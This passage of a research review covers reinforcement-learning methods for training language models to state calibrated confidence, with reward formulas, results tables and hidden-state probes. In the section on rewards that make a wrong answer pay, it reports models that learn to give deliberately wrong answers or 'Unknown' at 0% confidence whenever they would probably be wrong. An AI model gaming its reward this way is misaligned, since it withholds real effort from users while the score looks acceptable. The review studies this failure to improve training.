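In one variant, the researchers first fine-tuned the mathematics model on 500 uncertainty analyses written by R1. This gave the lowest ECE, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions dropped to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

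### Rewards that make a wrong answer pay

Small changes to this reward can make giving up more profitable than trying. If the Brier score counts with weight $w$, the best average reward for an answer with probability $p$ is

$$p - w\,p(1-p)$$

With $w = 1$, the expected reward is $p^2$, which is never negative. With $w = 2$, it is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets zero reward, so the model does better by giving such an answer to every question it would probably get wrong. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithm of the confidence raises this threshold to about 65%.

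*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* shows this in its experiments. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training on HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Outcome and Brier, $w = 1$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Outcome and Brier, $w = 2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
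| Outcome and logarithm | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the weight reduced the number of right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts. A typical response late in training was "Unknown" with 0% confidence. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the doubled weight and the logarithm each reduced accuracy to zero. On BigMath, where the model solved most problems, the doubled weight barely reduced accuracy.

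"Unknown" is a good reply to a question the model would probably get wrong, and TruthRL's penalty sets the threshold for answering at 50%. But the reward gives a false answer with 0% confidence the same score as "Unknown", and the total loss on DeepMath-103K resembles the collapse into abstention that Che and colleagues described.

The logarithmic score causes problems in some tasks but not others. When Damani and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% with the Brier score. But in an artificial task, where the model saw at most five draws and had to guess which of five symbols would come next, training with the logarithmic score led it to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time.

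The researchers who compared the rewards also prove that safe ones are closely related to the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. Suppose a model that states confidence $c$ is treated as answering at every target $t$ below $c$ and abstaining at every target above it. A right answer earns 1 at each target and a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$. Weighting each target by $2(1-t)$ and adding up gives

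$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 2c - c^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2$$

for right and wrong answers. These are exactly the values of Damani and colleagues' reward, so a single number can stand in for a whole series of tests with different penalties.

A reward can satisfy the theory and still lower accuracy. One that gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one never makes giving up the better choice, but a model trained with it got 33% of the easy problems in DeepMath-103K right, compared with 53% for the outcome reward. This may be because it rewards uncertain answers too little. An answer with a 40% chance of being right receives at most 0.09 on average under this reward, 0.16 under Damani and colleagues' reward and 0.40 under the outcome reward.

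### Models that start with a few favourite numbers

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidences that a model states. Wang and colleagues studied confidence priors, the numbers a model favours before this training. They sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the models gave wrong answers the same few high numbers as right ones.

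They show that the push towards a given number is proportional to how often the model already states it:

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating number $i$, $u_i$ is the average reward for stating it, and $J$ is the average reward over all the numbers. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right but states 95% in 99 of 100 responses and 30% in the other one. The push towards 30% is about 0.004. If the model stated 30% and 95% equally often, the push would be about 0.11, or 25 times as strong. With eight responses per question, a model that states 30% in only 1 of 100 responses would state it at least once on only 8% of such questions.

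When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model switched among the few confidence values it usually gave until its average confidence was about right, but it did not learn which answers should get lower confidence. Damani and colleagues' own results for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA also fit this, since ECE fell only to 0.23 and AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.58. On unfamiliar questions, though, AUROC rose more, from 0.59 to 0.71.

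Wang and colleagues add a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the share of responses that are right and its own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, right responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average target is 60%, the same as the share that are right. They then balance the data so that low and high targets appear equally often. The model learns to state confidence from all the responses but learns reasoning only from the right ones. They report lower calibration error and better separation of right from wrong answers with five reinforcement-learning methods on 16 benchmarks, at similar accuracy.

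Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) use only supervised fine-tuning in *EPICAR*. They train a model on its own correct solutions and also train it to judge every solution it wrote, answering "yes" if the solution is correct and "no" if it is wrong. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to "yes". For Qwen3-8B, ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.131 and accuracy rose by four points, but for Qwen3-1.7B, ECE rose from 0.101 to 0.297.

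### Confidence before and after thinking

*CALIBER*, from Cohere Labs, trains a model to state its confidence both before and after thinking. The target for the early estimate is the share of right answers among the group of responses that GRPO samples to a question, and the target for the late one depends on whether the response itself is right. If six of eight responses are right, the early target is 75% for all eight, and the late target is 100% for the six right responses and 0% for the two wrong ones.

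The choice of target matters more for the late estimate. Using the group's share there would reward the same number for right and wrong answers to the same question, so training would not teach the model to tell them apart. For the early estimate, the true probability is the best number to state under either target, though the group's share is less noisy.

The early estimate's target is the same for the whole group, so its reward hardly varies between responses and the other rewards overwhelm it. The researchers therefore trained the early estimate without the correctness and late-confidence rewards for the first 400 of 500 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 on a 30-billion-parameter one. The training questions were mathematics problems. Each cell in the table gives ECE, then AUROC, for the late confidence.

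| Model and test | Before | Outcome reward | Damani and colleagues' reward | *CALIBER* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.208 / 0.644 | 0.211 / 0.502 | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.028 / 0.806 |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.137 / 0.609 | 0.162 / 0.528 | 0.029 / 0.807 | 0.022 / 0.797 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.276 / 0.763 | 0.317 / 0.674 | 0.161 / 0.814 | 0.082 / 0.809 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.298 / 0.597 | 0.418 / 0.509 | 0.144 / 0.808 | 0.111 / 0.857 |
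| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.720 / 0.592 | 0.789 / 0.627 | 0.546 / 0.655 | 0.296 / 0.669 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.887 / 0.583 | 0.942 / 0.506 | 0.437 / 0.670 | 0.399 / 0.673 |

*CALIBER*'s method lowered accuracy on mathematics by one to two points compared with the outcome reward. For the 30B model, it was hardly better on mathematics than Damani and colleagues' reward, and the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint using the same test on which they report results. Its clearest advantage over that reward is on unfamiliar questions. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the 30B model's accuracy was 42.8% with Damani and colleagues' reward, 58.0% with *CALIBER* and 59.9% with the outcome reward.

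Swapping the two targets raised ECE on all three unfamiliar tests for both models. On TriviaQA, for example, the larger model's ECE rose from 0.111 to 0.256. Thinking changed the stated confidence only a little. On unfamiliar tests, the smaller model's confidence rose by about five points between the early and late estimates when its answer was right, and fell by about four when it was wrong.

No method made the models well calibrated on SimpleQA. They answered about 5% of its questions correctly, but the best-trained ones had an average confidence of roughly 35 to 45%, estimated by adding ECE to accuracy.

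### Does outcome training destroy the signal or leave it unspoken?

The table also allows a direct test of the outcome reward, because each model started from the same checkpoint under every method. With the outcome reward, the 30B model's accuracy on TriviaQA rose by about five points, but its average confidence seems to have risen from about 82% to 99%. The outcome reward gives no credit for stating high confidence, so this rise was probably a side effect of other changes in the model. The model's AUROC fell to about chance on all three tests.

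Damani and colleagues' results suggest that outcome training doesn't erase a model's information about whether its answers are right. On HotpotQA, their outcome-trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, but the probability it gave to the tokens of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72. On mathematics, the token probabilities were nearly useless (0.52), but a simple probe of the model's final hidden state reached 0.65, and a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier that read the model's solutions reached 0.78. The classifier result is weaker evidence about the model itself, because a capable classifier can spot mistakes that the model missed.

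Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, argue that the uncertainty signal exists before any calibration training. On factual questions, they used the same reward as Damani and colleagues, $2c-c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the model's stated confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

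They then compared the model's internals before and after training. Training changed the predicted confidence digits but barely changed the words of the reasoning. The geometry of the hidden states at the confidence digits also stayed almost the same in every layer, as one would expect if training only taught the model to state something it already represented. However, this measure reflects the overall pattern of the hidden states, so it could miss a small new component that carries the confidence.

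A probe of the untrained model gives more direct evidence. The probe used the model's hidden states to flag answers that were likely to be wrong. It caught 86% of the wrong answers, and 89% of its flags were correct, although the untrained model had stated more than 50% confidence in 88.5% of its wrong answers. But much of the probe's success could come from recognising the type of question, because the question sets differed greatly in difficulty. The untrained model got about 55% right on TriviaQA and 6% on MuSiQue. If the five sets contributed equally, a probe that merely recognised TriviaQA questions and flagged everything else would catch about 88% of the wrong answers, and 81% of its flags would be correct. Yao and colleagues' probe figures, which appear to be mislabelled, don't resolve this.

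Outcome training seems to leave intact most of a model's information about whether it is right, but the model doesn't report it. Training the model to report it afterwards may be harder than doing so from the start. Damani and colleagues took their outcome-trained model and trained only the part of its response that analyses and states confidence. ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.53, compared with 0.69 when they trained accuracy and confidence together from the pretrained model. A likely reason, based on Wang and colleagues' analysis, is that a model that says 100% almost every time rarely tries a lower number and so rarely earns a reward for one.

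The evidence would be stronger if someone fitted the same probe to one model before and after outcome training, on questions of similar difficulty. That would show how much of the signal, if any, the training removes.

### Size of the models

Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest, in *CALIBER*, had 30 billion. *CALIBER* is also the only one of these studies from a model developer, Cohere, but it describes a research experiment, not how Cohere trains its products. The rewards DeepSeek describes for R1 include none for stated confidence. The results for 7 and 30 billion parameters give no sign that the method stops working as models grow, but a frontier developer would also have to combine it with many other rewards. In *CALIBER*, with only four rewards, the noisier ones drowned out the one for early confidence.
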